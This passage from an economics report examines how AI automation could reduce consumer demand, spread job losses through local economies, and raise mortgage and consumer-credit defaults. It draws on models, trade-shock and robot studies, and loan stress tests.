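Suppose ten firms employ clerks at $45,000 a year. In an illustration from the paper, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their pay on the firms' products, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of what they lose. Replacing a clerk then saves a firm $31,500 and removes $15,750 of sales, but the ten firms share that loss, so the firm that replaced the clerk loses only $1,575. As a result, the firms automate 1.9 times as much as they would if they acted together. If none of them automates everything, they also give up about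 four-fifths of the extra profit they would have earned by holding back.

The trap is worst when AI is only a little cheaper than people. If AI cost 70 percent of a clerk's wage and were equally easy to use for every task, a firm would gain $11,925 for each clerk it replaced, whatever its rivals did. Once all ten firms had replaced their clerks, each would be worse off by $2,250 per clerk than if none had.

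This result depends heavily on the gap between the shares of their money that workers and owners spend on the firms' products. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on those products. If owners instead spend a fraction h of their gains on them, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then allow, the lost demand per worker falls to ℓ − h × s. In the clerk example, the loss reaches zero and the trap disappears when h is 50 percent, the same share that workers spend. The trap also disappears if displaced workers recover all their pay, or if one firm has the whole market and so bears the full loss of sales.

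Better AI doesn't help in the model. If it produces more per task, prices fall in proportion and customers spend the same number of dollars, while each firm automates further to take sales from its rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that customers' dollars then buy more, so their measure understates the benefit of better AI. Universal basic income doesn't change the firms' choices, because it raises sales by the same amount however much they automate. A tax of ℓ × (1 − 1/N) on each automated job would change them, and it comes to $14,175 in the clerk example.

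The model has only one market and one period. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this makes the danger look smaller than it is, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others. But the model also leaves out investment. The money firms pay for AI disappears from the model, although in reality it becomes income for chipmakers, builders and electricians.

The model also gives little support to the idea that professional layoffs could set off a fall in demand. If the whole economy is treated as one market, and Patterson's estimates of the marginal propensity to consume replace the model's assumed spending shares, a clerk's layoff removes about $31,000 of spending and a professional's about $28,000. If AI costs 30 percent of the wage in both cases, it saves $31,500 on the clerk and $105,000 on the professional. The lost spending therefore offsets almost all of the saving from replacing clerks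 but only about a quarter of the saving from replacing professionals. If firms were actually caught in the trap, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would expect profits to shrink during mass layoffs, especially in industries with many competitors, but they say job losses have been too small so far to test this.

### When automation raises or lowers consumption in the long run

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models the effects of automation after the economy has fully adjusted. In the model, prices and interest rates move until buyers take everything firms produce, so consumption can't fall for lack of customers. Consumption falls if the economy produces less or uses more of its output for other purposes.

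Households in Bayraktar's model have low or high skills, can move between the two groups, and save for bad times. Automation takes over tasks from low-skilled workers and makes high-skilled workers more productive. It also makes existing equipment obsolete sooner and creates profits that belong partly to American households. Bayraktar compares an adverse scenario with an optimistic one in which AI raises productivity more, takes over fewer low-skilled tasks and makes little equipment obsolete.

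| Change from an economy without automation | Adverse scenario | Optimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Output | −22% | +44% |
| Consumption | −51% | +18% |
| Capital stock | −20% | +63% |
| Pay of a low-skilled worker | −78% | −26% |
| Pay of a high-skilled worker | +42% | +89% |

In both of Bayraktar's scenarios, low-skilled workers lose pay and high-skilled workers gain. Even in the optimistic one, low-skilled households with little wealth consume 17 percent less than they would without automation. In the Citrini scenario, by contrast, professionals lose most, so Bayraktar's adverse results can't support a forecast about professional layoffs.

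Retraining makes a large difference in Bayraktar's model. Bayraktar held automation at the level of the adverse scenario and changed only how it affects people's chances of moving between skill groups. When automation pushes people into low-skilled work, 31 percent of households are high-skilled and consumption is 0.61 units. When it helps them move up, 69 percent are high-skilled and consumption is 1.16 units, close to the 1.25 in an economy without automation.

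Ownership matters much less for total consumption. Raising the American share of automation profits from zero to 60 percent lifts consumption only from 0.602 to 0.611, though it protects households that own shares. Replacing obsolete equipment accounts for more than a third of the fall in consumption in the adverse scenario. Bayraktar had no direct estimate of the obsolescence rate and chose it as a stress test, so the size of the 51 percent fall is weak evidence of what AI will do.

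### How many jobs survive when prices fall

Whether layoffs happen depends partly on how much more customers buy when AI makes a product cheaper. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 2, a 1 percent price cut raises sales by about 2 percent. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for the same jobs as people, at 70 percent of the human wage.

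| Elasticity of demand | Rise in unemployment, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.3 |

AI does about a third of the work in every row. When demand is elastic, firms grow enough to keep nearly all of their human workers. Cheaper AI can save jobs in the simulation because it encourages firms to expand. When AI cost as much as people, unemployment rose by 9.2 points without any layoffs, because AI applicants filled so many openings.

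Fofanah invented the parameters and held wages fixed, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The elasticities are also for a single firm. A law firm that cuts its fees can win clients from its rivals, but if every law firm cuts fees at once, only new demand for legal work can keep lawyers employed. The low end of the table is probably the better guide when a whole profession automates together. The simulation also leaves out the loop in the Citrini scenario, since customers' spending doesn't depend on whether they still have jobs.

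### What could make up for the lost spending

If white-collar workers hold half of American jobs, as CitriniResearch assumes, cutting 2 percent of those jobs would put about 1.5 million people out of work. If each of them spent $28,000 less, the estimate for case B, consumer spending would fall by about $43 billion in the first year.

AI investment has recently grown by much more than that. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were on course to raise their capital spending from $212 billion in 2024 to about $361 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Patterson and Thakker, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Do More Harm Than Good for U.S. Growth?*. (Rebecca Patterson of the Council on Foreign Relations is not the economist who estimated MPCs.) Citadel Securities estimated total AI investment at $650 billion, or 2 percent of national output, in early 2026. But investment adds to growth only while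 it is rising, and part of it pays for chips made abroad. The boom also creates jobs for electricians and construction crews, but few laid-off lawyers could move into them quickly.

Rising share prices also support spending. The shares of Nvidia and the largest AI-focused technology companies gained nearly $2.25 trillion in the first seven months of 2025. Patterson and Thakker calculated that this would raise consumer spending by $63 billion to $112 billion over one to two years, or about 3 to 5 cents per dollar gained, using what they call conservative estimates from the Federal Reserve and the National Bureau of Economic Research. Bayraktar uses a lower figure of 1.6 cents, which is calibrated rather than measured and assumes that 87 percent of the gains go to people who spend less than a cent of each extra dollar. At that rate the same gain would add about $37 billion.

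Owners spend those few cents per dollar of share value, which can rise by many times the yearly savings from a layoff. If investors expected the savings to last and valued companies at 20 times yearly profits, each dollar saved per year would add $20 to share values and between 33 cents and $1 to spending. That would more than replace the 19 cents that a laid-off professional cuts, but it might not replace the 68 cents that a clerk cuts. Owners' spending therefore offsets a larger share of the lost demand when high earners lose their jobs. The offset would be smaller if foreigners owned many of the shares or if competition forced companies to pass the savings on to customers.

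Share prices can also fall. The same group of companies had gained $10.3 trillion since late 2022. If they lost all of it, spending would fall by roughly $290 billion to $510 billion, based on Patterson and Thakker's estimates, or seven to twelve times as much as after 1.5 million professional layoffs. A stock market crash is therefore a more plausible route to the slump in the Citrini scenario than the layoffs. It could happen without any job losses if AI disappoints investors.

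Lower prices would raise the real income of everyone who still has a job. But when AI replaces professionals, software, legal work and financial services are likely to get cheaper first. Businesses buy much of this, and households benefit from that part only when those businesses cut their own prices.

Of the offsets to a fall in demand, unemployment insurance weakens most when high earners lose pay, because weekly benefits are capped. Interest-rate cuts probably become less effective too. They work partly by encouraging households to buy homes or refinance mortgages, and lenders are reluctant to refinance a large mortgage for someone who has just lost a large salary. The Federal Reserve may also have less room to cut rates if AI investment pushes up prices. Household electricity prices rose 6.5 percent in the year to May 2025, and by more in some states with many data centers.

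Cheaper borrowing could still support demand through other buyers, such as companies building factories and people with secure jobs. CitriniResearch is right that this wouldn't restore the value of a product manager's skills, but total spending can recover even if those skills stay devalued. Government transfers could replace lost pay more directly. Citadel Securities expects democracies to provide them if displacement becomes severe, whereas in the Citrini scenario politicians are still arguing about them when unemployment passes 10 percent.

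## How job losses spread through a local economy

When an insurer closes its claims office in a town, the laid-off clerks spend less at the supermarket and the hairdresser, and those businesses then cut hours or staff. Rising share prices and data-center construction can make up for this lost spending nationally without helping the town, because most of the shareholders and the electricians who build the data centers live elsewhere.

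### From one lost job to the next

Economists call the number of nearby jobs that depend on each job the *local multiplier*. Suppose 100 clerks lose their jobs and their households each spend $31,000 less over the year, as in case A. Assume half of that money would have gone to local businesses, which spend half their revenue on local staff. Those businesses would pay $775,000 less in wages, or about 22 jobs at $35,000 each. The workers who lose those jobs also spend less, and after all the later rounds the local economy has lost about 27 jobs in addition to the original 100.

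The same calculation for 100 professionals who each spend $28,000 less gives a loss of about 24 local jobs. But when a professional moves to another city, the local economy loses all of the household's spending. If each household spent $80,000 a year, 100 departures would eliminate about 69 local jobs. Moving may be the best choice for the professional, and it reduces competition for those still looking for work, but it hurts local shops more than staying would.

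### Comparing places by their earlier industries

A town that loses factory jobs after imports rise might have lost them anyway. A 2013 study by Autor, Dorn and Hanson dealt with this problem by comparing commuting zones, the groups of counties within which most people both live and work. Their later papers measure each zone's exposure to Chinese imports as:

M_i = Σ_j s_ij × G_j

Here s_ij is industry j's share of jobs in zone i before the surge, and G_j is the national growth in Chinese imports of that industry's goods, as a percentage of the American market for them. If 10 percent of a zone's jobs were in furniture, where imports grew by 20 percent of the market, and 5 percent were in machinery, where imports grew by 4 percent, the zone's exposure is 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 4, or 2.2 percentage points.

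Two further steps make the comparison more credible. American imports can grow because Americans want more of a product, so the study uses only the part of the growth that can be predicted from Chinese sales to eight other rich countries. It also adjusts for each zone's share of factory jobs, so in effect it compares a furniture town with a town that has the same share of factory jobs but makes things China did not export in bulk.

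The method measures how much worse exposed places did than others, not how many jobs the country lost, and it misses gains that everyone shared, such as cheaper goods. According to a critique published by AEI, a Washington think tank, people often misread the studies on this point.

### What Chinese imports did to exposed places

The 2013 study, which covered the years to 2007, found that places losing factory jobs to imports neither gained other jobs to replace them nor lost many residents, so the share of adults with work fell almost one for one with the loss of factory jobs. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) extended the analysis to 2019. China's share of the American market had leveled off around 2010, but exposed places still had lower employment in 2019. Import competition had cut the share of adults in manufacturing work by 1.54 percentage points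 and the overall employment rate by 86 percent of that amount.

The damage was greatest in places with few college graduates. In the less educated half of the country, each additional percentage point of import exposure lowered the share of adults in manufacturing by 1.74 points and the share in any job by 2.47 points. That implies about 42 jobs lost outside manufacturing for every 100 lost in factories, though both estimates are imprecise. This is more than the 27 in the invented example, perhaps because factories also buy from nearby suppliers. A furniture maker that closes stops buying plywood and screws, but an insurer that automates its claims office stays in business, so AI may do less harm to suppliers.

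Places with more graduates also lost factory jobs, but their overall employment rate eventually rose, partly because people left. By 2019, each additional point of import exposure had reduced the working-age population in these places by about 9 percent, but it had no effect on the working-age population in less educated places.

### Robots

Robots are a closer comparison with AI in one respect, because the employer stays open and produces more with fewer people. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) applied the same kind of design to 19 industries, using robot adoption in European countries that were ahead of the United States. Between 1993 and 2007, American employers added about one industrial robot per thousand workers. In the average commuting zone, this reduced the share of adults with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with a zone with no exposure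 to robots.

Each added robot eliminated about six local jobs, including jobs lost when displaced workers spent less. Employment also fell in construction, retail and personal services, where there were few robots. The national loss was smaller, at an estimated 3.3 jobs per robot, because cheaper goods and higher profits benefit people in other places. The national estimate is less certain than the local one because it depends on a model of how places trade with one another.

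The places most exposed to robots had not been doing worse between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that their later job losses just continued an earlier decline. But Acemoglu and Restrepo found no such losses from other information technology. AI is software, so its effects could resemble those of robots or those of other information technology. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory, the effect depends on whether a machine takes over tasks that people did or makes people better at the tasks they keep.

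### Why places recover when their workers don't

In *Places versus people*, the newest study in the series, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) tracked individuals as well as places by linking payroll records from 43 states to census and tax data for 2000 to 2019. They compared commuting zones one standard deviation apart in import exposure and measured changes in jobs as a percentage of the working-age population in 2000.

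| Effect of higher import exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of adults with a job, percentage points | −1.4 | about −1 |

By 2019, exposed places had gained more jobs than other places, but a smaller share of their adults were employed because their population had also grown faster, by about 5 percent. For example, if a town with 100 adults and 70 jobs gains 2.1 jobs and five adults, its employment rate drops from 70 percent to 68.7 percent.

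Most of the new jobs went to new workers, including people who had been children in 2000 and immigrants taking their first American job. Factory workers moving into other local work accounted for less than 15 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment. More than half of the job gains were in health care and education, and much of the rest was in shops and restaurants. Jobs in the lowest-paid third of the national earnings distribution made up 62 percent of the net gain, while jobs in the top third made up 6 percent. College graduates got almost all of the net new jobs and women got nearly three-quarters, while employment of native-born white and Black people without degrees fell.

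Workers in exposed places also became less likely to take a job in another commuting zone. They may have lacked the money to move, wanted to stay near family, or stayed because local living costs were falling. Other places where they could have used their skills may also have been losing jobs. Autor and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

The rebound in jobs is less certain than the lasting damage to employment rates. The 2021 paper found small population losses in exposed places, while the 2025 study finds growth. The estimated growth shrinks from 5 percent to 3 percent after adjusting for the earlier age mix or growth of the population, so some of it may be unrelated to imports. Autor and colleagues reply that the population of these places began to grow quickly only around 2010, well after the import surge began. The 2019 gap in employment rates is not statistically significant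 in the 2025 study, but the 2021 paper found a lasting gap with different data.

Factory jobs declined over the long run mostly because fewer young men without degrees entered them, and AI's effect has so far also appeared mostly in hiring. If AI followed the trade pattern, a city that stopped hiring junior analysts could have more jobs than before within 15 years, many of them in hospitals and restaurants. Total local employment would then have recovered, even if the graduates who had expected to be analysts never caught up.

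### Marriage and children

Job losses affect families differently depending on whether men or women lose the jobs. *When Work Disappears* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2019) splits each place's import exposure by the share of men and women in the affected industries. The table shows the effect of a one-percentage-point rise in import competition per decade, roughly the average increase between 1990 and 2014.

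| Outcome | Competition in men's jobs | Competition in women's jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 18–39 who are married, percentage points | −3.6 | +2.0 |
| Yearly births per 1,000 women aged 20–39 | −4.7 | +2.0 |
| Mothers who are unmarried, percentage points | +3.3 | −2.6 |
| Children in poverty, percentage points | +2.1 | −1.1 (could be zero) |

The results fit a theory by the economist Gary Becker, in which couples gain more from marriage when one partner earns much more than the other. Men usually earned more, so the gap narrowed and fewer couples married when men lost work, while the gap widened when women did. Men aged 18 to 25 who lost factory work mostly ended up neither working nor studying, while women of that age went to school.

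Imports reduced marriage overall because they hurt men's employment more than women's. Men lost about as many factory jobs as women but also lost work outside manufacturing. Over a decade, deaths among young men also rose relative to deaths among young women, by 64 per 100,000 people. Drugs and alcohol accounted for about 30 percent of that increase.

AI layoffs among clerical workers would fall mainly on women. Taken at face value, the trade results imply that these layoffs would lead to slightly more marriage and more births. But many clerical workers are older than the women in the study, so the results may not apply to them. And a woman who marries, or stays married, because she can no longer support herself isn't necessarily better off.

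School may also offer less protection from job loss this time if it leads to office jobs. If a child's only working parent is a clerk who loses that job, the household would lose most of its income. In 1990, 47 percent of children living with a single parent who had no partner in the home were poor. The estimated effect of job losses in women's industries on poverty is too imprecise to rule out an increase in poverty among such children.

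### Where AI exposure is highest

*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), from Digital Planet, a research center at Tufts University, ranks American places by the share of jobs they could lose to AI in the next two to five years. San Jose has the highest share of any large metropolitan area. Washington, Durham, San Francisco, Seattle, Austin, Boston and Raleigh also rank high, as do university towns such as Boulder and Ann Arbor. New York is projected to lose the most jobs, more than 600,000. The places with the lowest shares include Kokomo, Indiana, and Enid, Oklahoma, where more of the work is physical.

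The central projection in Digital Planet's *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology* is a loss of 9.3 million jobs nationally, about 6 percent of those analyzed. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 2.7 million to 19.5 million. The model combines data on the occupations in each area with ratings of how exposed each occupation is to AI. It assumes that each additional percentage point of automation removes 0.75 points of jobs, and it leaves out any new jobs that AI creates. Payroll data through mid-2026 show no job losses near this size, so the model's ranking of places is more useful than its totals.

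Manning and colleagues found that exposed occupations whose workers would struggle to find new jobs make up 3.9 percent of jobs nationally and between 2.4 and 6.9 percent in individual metropolitan areas. The shares are highest in smaller places with many office clerks, such as the state capitals Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky, and university towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma. Exposed workers who are well placed to adapt are most concentrated in San Jose and Seattle. University towns have high shares of both groups, probably because universities employ many researchers and many secretaries.

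Even the highest of these clerical shares is far below the share of adults who worked in manufacturing in the old factory towns. In the North Hickory area of North Carolina, a furniture-making center, 43 percent of working-age adults had manufacturing jobs in 2000. But if AI eliminated half of the vulnerable office jobs, an average area would still lose jobs equal to about 1.5 percent of its working-age adults. That is close to the loss of factory jobs from higher import exposure, which had reached 1.4 percent by 2019. Unlike imports, AI would cause this loss nearly everywhere.

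### How far the comparison holds for professionals

Professionals have better prospects than factory workers if their city loses jobs. College graduates are more likely to move when local jobs disappear, and the more educated places in the 2021 trade study recovered partly because people left. Many exposed professionals also live in large cities. Research on firm closures by Enrico Moretti and Moises Yi, cited by Manning and Aguirre, found that displaced workers do better in larger labor markets, and that the advantage is especially large for college graduates.

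Professional layoffs could hurt nearby businesses more than layoffs of less skilled workers. Moretti estimated in 2010 that each additional skilled job in an industry that sells outside the city supports about 2.5 jobs in local services, compared with about one for each less skilled job. These figures are much larger than those in the invented example, partly because a new job can bring in a new household that spends its whole budget in the city. Layoffs may not undo the whole effect, since a programmer with savings can keep eating out for months. Lawyers and accountants with local clients also support fewer local service jobs, because they bring in little money from outside.

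A diverse local economy should help too, but the evidence is weaker. In the 2021 study, imports reduced employment mainly in places that relied on a few industries, though the difference between those places and more diverse ones was usually not statistically significant.

All these advantages depend on AI not displacing other professional work. Only a few places were hit harder by Chinese imports than Raleigh, but Raleigh had twice Hickory's share of college graduates and depended far less on factories. San Jose lost computer manufacturing, but its well-paid jobs outside manufacturing grew so fast that Autor and colleagues excluded it from their 2025 study as an outlier. Both cities now rank near the top of the Tufts index because of the kinds of jobs that grew there. A software developer laid off in San Jose could move to Seattle or Austin, but those cities are about as exposed to AI.

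Clerks in a town like Frankfort work in offices that will probably stay open, so the town is unlikely to empty out as some factory towns did. But they have little saved to pay for a move, and the nearby jobs they could do most easily are other clerical jobs. Their situation may be more like that of the less educated places in the trade studies, where few people left and employment was still lower almost two decades later.

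## How job loss reaches mortgages, consumer credit and house prices

A household that loses a paycheck still owes the same rent or mortgage payment, car payment and card minimum every month. The loss reaches lenders later than shops because most people cut their spending and use up their savings before they miss a payment. How many default, and on which loans, depends on what they owe and how much cash they have.

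### Which bills go unpaid first

Most people who run short of money will let credit cards and car loans lapse before they miss a mortgage payment, Greg Willett, chief economist at the rental insurance company LeaseLock, said in an article carried by WTOP, a Washington news station. That makes sense because a missed card payment brings fees and a worse credit record, while a family that misses mortgage payments can lose its house. This is one industry economist's view, though, and a clerk who needs a car to get to interviews might pay the car loan before the rent.

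Two invented households show how much the timing can vary. Both receive the unemployment benefits used earlier for the clerk and the lawyer, $433 and $600 a week for six months. The clerk lives alone and spends $3,100 a month: $1,300 on rent, $450 on a car loan, $150 on card minimums and $1,200 on everything else. Benefits leave the clerk about $1,220 a month short. Having $1,250 on hand, as is typical of the unemployed households in the Chase study, would cover that gap for one month. Skipping the card and car payments then saves $600 a month, but the clerk still has to halve spending on food, utilities and everything else or fall behind on the rent.

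The lawyer spends $8,200 a month, including $4,000 on the mortgage, property tax and insurance, and $700 on a car loan. With $60,000 in savings, the lawyer can pay every bill for about nine months.

Lenders usually call a loan seriously delinquent when it is 90 days late. The clerk would reach that point about four months after the layoff and the lawyer after about a year. A wave of clerical layoffs would therefore show up in credit data fairly quickly, while professional layoffs could take several quarters to show up.

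### Why people stop paying their mortgages

Economists have three explanations for mortgage default. In a *strategic* default, the owner could pay but walks away because the house is worth less than the loan (known as negative equity, or being underwater). In a *cash-flow* default, an event such as a job loss leaves the owner unable to pay, whatever the house is worth. The *double trigger* theory holds that default requires both a loss of income and negative equity.

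Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2008), in *Negative Equity and Foreclosure*, used Massachusetts property records to follow homeowners through a slump in which the state's house prices fell 22.7 percent between 1988 and 1993. They identified about 100,300 borrowers who were probably underwater at the end of 1991. Only 6.4 percent of them lost their homes to foreclosure over the next three years. (Foote and colleagues estimated each owner's equity from the original loan and local prices, and couldn't see whether the owner had paid down the loan or refinanced.)

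They argue that underwater owners, who owe more than their houses are worth, usually have good reason to keep paying if their income is steady, because the houses may recover their value. Owners with equity who can't pay will sell and repay the loan. Foreclosure therefore requires both negative equity and an inability to pay. They cite the 2001 recession, when people lost jobs but few owners were underwater, and no wave of foreclosures followed.

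Ganong and Noel (2023), in *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?*, reached a different answer for default, which they define as missing three payments. They linked the mortgage records of 3.2 million borrowers to the same people's bank accounts at Chase. Their difficulty was that no data set lists everything that can go wrong in a household, and a bank account measures it only roughly. They solved this by using defaulters who were not underwater as a benchmark. Those borrowers had nothing to gain by walking away, so some life event must have caused their defaults. Ganong and Noel then compared the fall in income before default in the two groups:

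Share of underwater defaults that need a life event = (U_d − U) ÷ (A_d − U)

Ganong and Noel estimate that 94 percent of defaults by underwater borrowers would not have happened without a drop in income. They compare the fall in income among underwater defaulters with the fall among other defaulters, after subtracting the average fall for all underwater borrowers from each. For example, if income fell by 24.5 percent for underwater defaulters, 26 percent for other defaulters and 1 percent for all underwater borrowers, the share would be 23.5 ÷ 25, or 94 percent. Using regional differences in house-price cycles, they also estimate that removing negative equity would prevent only 30 percent of underwater defaults. The two shares add up to 124 percent, so 24 percent of these defaults must need both a drop in income and negative equity.

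| Type of default | What is enough to cause it | Share of underwater defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Negative equity | 6% |
| Cash flow | A life event such as job loss | 70% |
| Double trigger | Only both together | 24% |

Earlier studies estimated that 30 to 70 percent of defaults were strategic. Many of them used the local unemployment rate as a proxy for a borrower's own job loss, which made job loss look less important than it was. Studies that try to link AI to missed payments by comparing cities or zip codes will face the same problem.

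The two studies can both be right, because an owner can miss payments without losing the house. Selling takes months, and banks are reluctant to lend against a house to someone without a paycheck, so even an owner with a lot of equity can miss three payments. That owner can still sell before the lender forecloses. Job loss alone is therefore enough to cause delinquencies, but large numbers of foreclosures probably also require falling house prices.

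The size of the down payment strongly affects whether selling the house would repay the loan. Suppose a professional owes $400,000 on a $650,000 house and selling costs 6 percent of the price. A sale would repay the loan unless the house had lost more than about 35 percent of its value. A clerk who has just bought a $300,000 house with 5 percent down owes $285,000. Selling it at the purchase price would bring in $282,000 after the same 6 percent costs, $3,000 less than the debt.

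### Who owes what

Americans owed $18.8 trillion in mid-2026, 70 percent of it in mortgages, according to the New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026). The table, based on the New York Fed's release of the same data, shows the main types of debt and the share of each that became at least 90 days late during the previous year.

| Debt | Owed in mid-2026 | Newly 90 days late, year to mid-2025 | Newly 90 days late, year to mid-2026 |
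|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $13.1 trillion | 1.29% | 1.52% |
| Home equity credit lines | $0.46 trillion | 1.15% | 1.15% |
| Car loans | $1.7 trillion | 2.93% | 3.00% |
| Student loans | $1.65 trillion | 12.88% | 7.83% |
| Credit cards | $1.27 trillion | 6.93% | 6.97% |

These figures come from credit reports, which researchers can sort by age or neighborhood but not by occupation. Clerical workers earn less and are more likely to rent, so credit cards and car loans make up more of what they owe. Those who own homes often made small down payments and have government-backed loans. The Federal Housing Administration insures mortgages with as little as 3.5 percent down.

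Neighborhood income gives a rough idea of how such borrowers are doing. In the lowest-income neighborhoods, 10.3 percent of card balances became seriously delinquent over the past year, compared with 4.4 percent in the wealthiest, according to New York Fed data reported in *Credit card debt hits record high as Americans struggle with cost-of-living* (Bragg, 2026).

Professionals owe far more in total, but mostly on mortgages that lenders consider very safe. McBride (2026) notes in *Q3 NY Fed Report* that a large majority of recent mortgages have gone to borrowers with credit scores above 760, and almost none to people below 620. Lenders were much less selective during the housing bubble of 2003 to 2006.

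New graduates usually don't own homes, but many have student loans. In the third quarter of 2026, 10.9 percent of student debt was more than 90 days late, according to Derby's *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter* (2026). Earlier in the year, some borrowers' troubles were still hidden because about 7 million borrowers did not have to make payments while courts and the government decided the fate of a repayment plan, according to the New York Fed's *CDIAC Regional Economic Presentation* (2026). Borrowers under 30 also had the highest rate of credit card debt becoming seriously delinquent, Bragg reports. People this age would ordinarily buy their first homes over the next decade.

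### Why lenders' tests depend on steady pay

A credit score summarizes how reliably someone has repaid debts. A debt-to-income ratio compares monthly debt payments with current monthly pay before tax. Neither accounts for whether the borrower's occupation will still exist in five years. For most of their history this mattered little, because someone who had held a good job and paid on time for ten years would probably keep doing so, and would usually find similar work after a layoff.

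The lawyer with the $4,700 in monthly mortgage and car payments earns $12,500 a month, so debt payments take 38 percent of gross pay. If the lawyer returns to work at 20 percent less pay, that share rises to 47 percent, above a lender's ceiling of, say, 43 percent. The lawyer could probably keep up the payments by cutting other spending heavily, but would no longer qualify for the same mortgage and might not be able to refinance. At half the old salary, debt payments would take 75 percent of gross pay, and the lawyer would have to sell the house.

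Lenders have good tools for short interruptions in income. Foote and colleagues compare *forbearance*, in which the lender lowers payments for a while and collects the difference later with interest, with *loan modification*, which permanently cuts the interest rate or the debt. They favor forbearance because only people who need it will ask for it, whereas almost every borrower would like a smaller debt. Forbearance works if the borrower's old income comes back. If AI has permanently lowered a profession's pay, forbearance only postpones default, and lenders are left with modification, which costs them much more.

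A lasting fall in a profession's pay would also hurt many borrowers at once, including those who never lost their jobs. After an ordinary layoff, a lawyer can sell their house to another lawyer. If lawyers' pay has fallen across the profession, the most likely buyers can no longer afford the price, and firms are not hiring the young associates who might have bought in a few years.

Lenders could respond by asking people in exposed occupations for larger down payments, as real estate broker Nelya Calev suggests in the WTOP article. Jeffrey Taylor of the mortgage services firm Mphasis Digital Risk doubts that an unemployment spike would change how lenders calculate debt-to-income ratios. Tighter rules would protect lenders on new loans but remove buyers from the market just as more owners needed to sell.

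### Borrowing and house prices after local job losses

The trade shock shows that job losses can raise household debt for years before they raise defaults. Jean-Noël Barrot, Erik Loualiche, Matthew Plosser and Julien Sauvagnat compared American regions between 2000 and 2007, using shipping costs to identify industries more open to foreign competition. Household debt grew faster where local industries were more exposed, mostly because owners borrowed against their homes.

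Those households borrowed while house prices were rising nationwide and credit was easy. Laid-off professionals today have plenty of equity, and home equity credit lines have grown by $142 billion since early 2022. But lenders want proof of income, so the professionals best able to borrow while unemployed will be those who opened a credit line before losing their jobs. The trade evidence suggests they would use it. It also suggests a later risk, since a household that has borrowed against its home has less equity left when prices fall.

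House prices fall further when people leave an area and no one replaces them. Anderson and Kogler, of the mortgage analytics company RiskSpan, point out that house prices in Houston, Oklahoma City and Calgary fell by 5 to 15 percent when oil prices collapsed in the mid-2010s. In Detroit, the long decline of car manufacturing held down house prices for years. National prices did not reflect what happened in either case. A fall of 5 to 15 percent would wipe out the equity of recent buyers with small down payments, but most long-standing owners would still owe much less than their homes are worth.

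Layoffs of professionals may lower local house prices more than factory layoffs did, because professionals are more willing to move away. Those who leave put their homes up for sale or vacate rented ones.

The AI industry is also creating wealth in the places most exposed to AI. Home prices in the San Francisco Bay Area rose by about 20 percent in every price range between 2020 and 2022, but Fortune (2026) reported in May that the market was increasingly split and that prices at the lower end had been falling. Daryl Fairweather, chief economist at the property company Redfin, said that many people had become very rich from AI while salaried office workers worried that it would replace them. That worry could keep buyers away before any layoffs happen, but high mortgage rates could also explain weak demand for cheaper homes.

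Commercial property shows a similar split. Olp (2026) reports in *AI driving deep divergence across real estate markets* that the property firm JLL and researchers at MIT found the strongest demand for space from AI companies in the markets with the most jobs exposed to AI. New offices and new millionaires could support prices in San Jose for some time. State capitals such as Frankfort, where the exposed workers are mostly clerks, lack that support.

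### Stress tests of AI job loss

Research on how AI affects loan defaults has so far consisted of *stress tests*, in which researchers assume a shock and calculate how many loans would go bad. No published study yet links borrowers' exposure to AI with payments they actually missed.

The most directly relevant study, *The Safe-Tail Paradox* (Hurlin and Pérignon, 2026), observes that the borrowers whom banks' scoring models rate safest tend to have stable, well-paid jobs, which are also the jobs most exposed to AI. Regulators require banks to hold capital of their own against each loan in case it fails, but require the least for the safest loans. Hurlin and Pérignon applied an AI shock to an artificial set of loans designed to resemble the French mortgage market. As AI adoption intensified, the capital banks needed rose six times as much for the safest class of borrowers as for the riskiest.

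Part of the reason is probably arithmetic. If AI adds half a percentage point to everyone's risk of default, a borrower whose risk was 0.2 percent becomes three and a half times as likely to default, while one whose risk was 5 percent becomes only a tenth more likely. The result therefore means that banks have prepared less for professionals' defaults, not that professionals would default more often than poorer borrowers.

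Anderson and Kogler tested $196 billion of American mortgages, about 500,000 loans, that lenders had bundled into securities and that fall outside the federal "qualified mortgage" standards. They assumed that unemployment rose and house prices fell as much as in the 2008 financial crisis, but with both changes concentrated in metropolitan areas with many AI-exposed jobs instead of places like Las Vegas and Phoenix. RiskSpan sells the kind of analysis they recommend.

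| Outcome over the life of the loans | Baseline | AI stress scenario |
|---|---|---|
| All loans: defaults | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| All loans: losses | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Defaults, debt at most 40% of home value | 0.96% | 2.24% |
| Defaults, debt above 80% of home value | 5.97% | 12.62% |

Defaults rose by more than 8 percentage points in Washington, San Francisco, Boston and Seattle, but by only 2.6 points in Riverside, California. Anderson and Kogler acknowledge that this pattern follows from how they distributed the shock. Losses grew faster than defaults because lenders recover less from each foreclosed house when prices have fallen.

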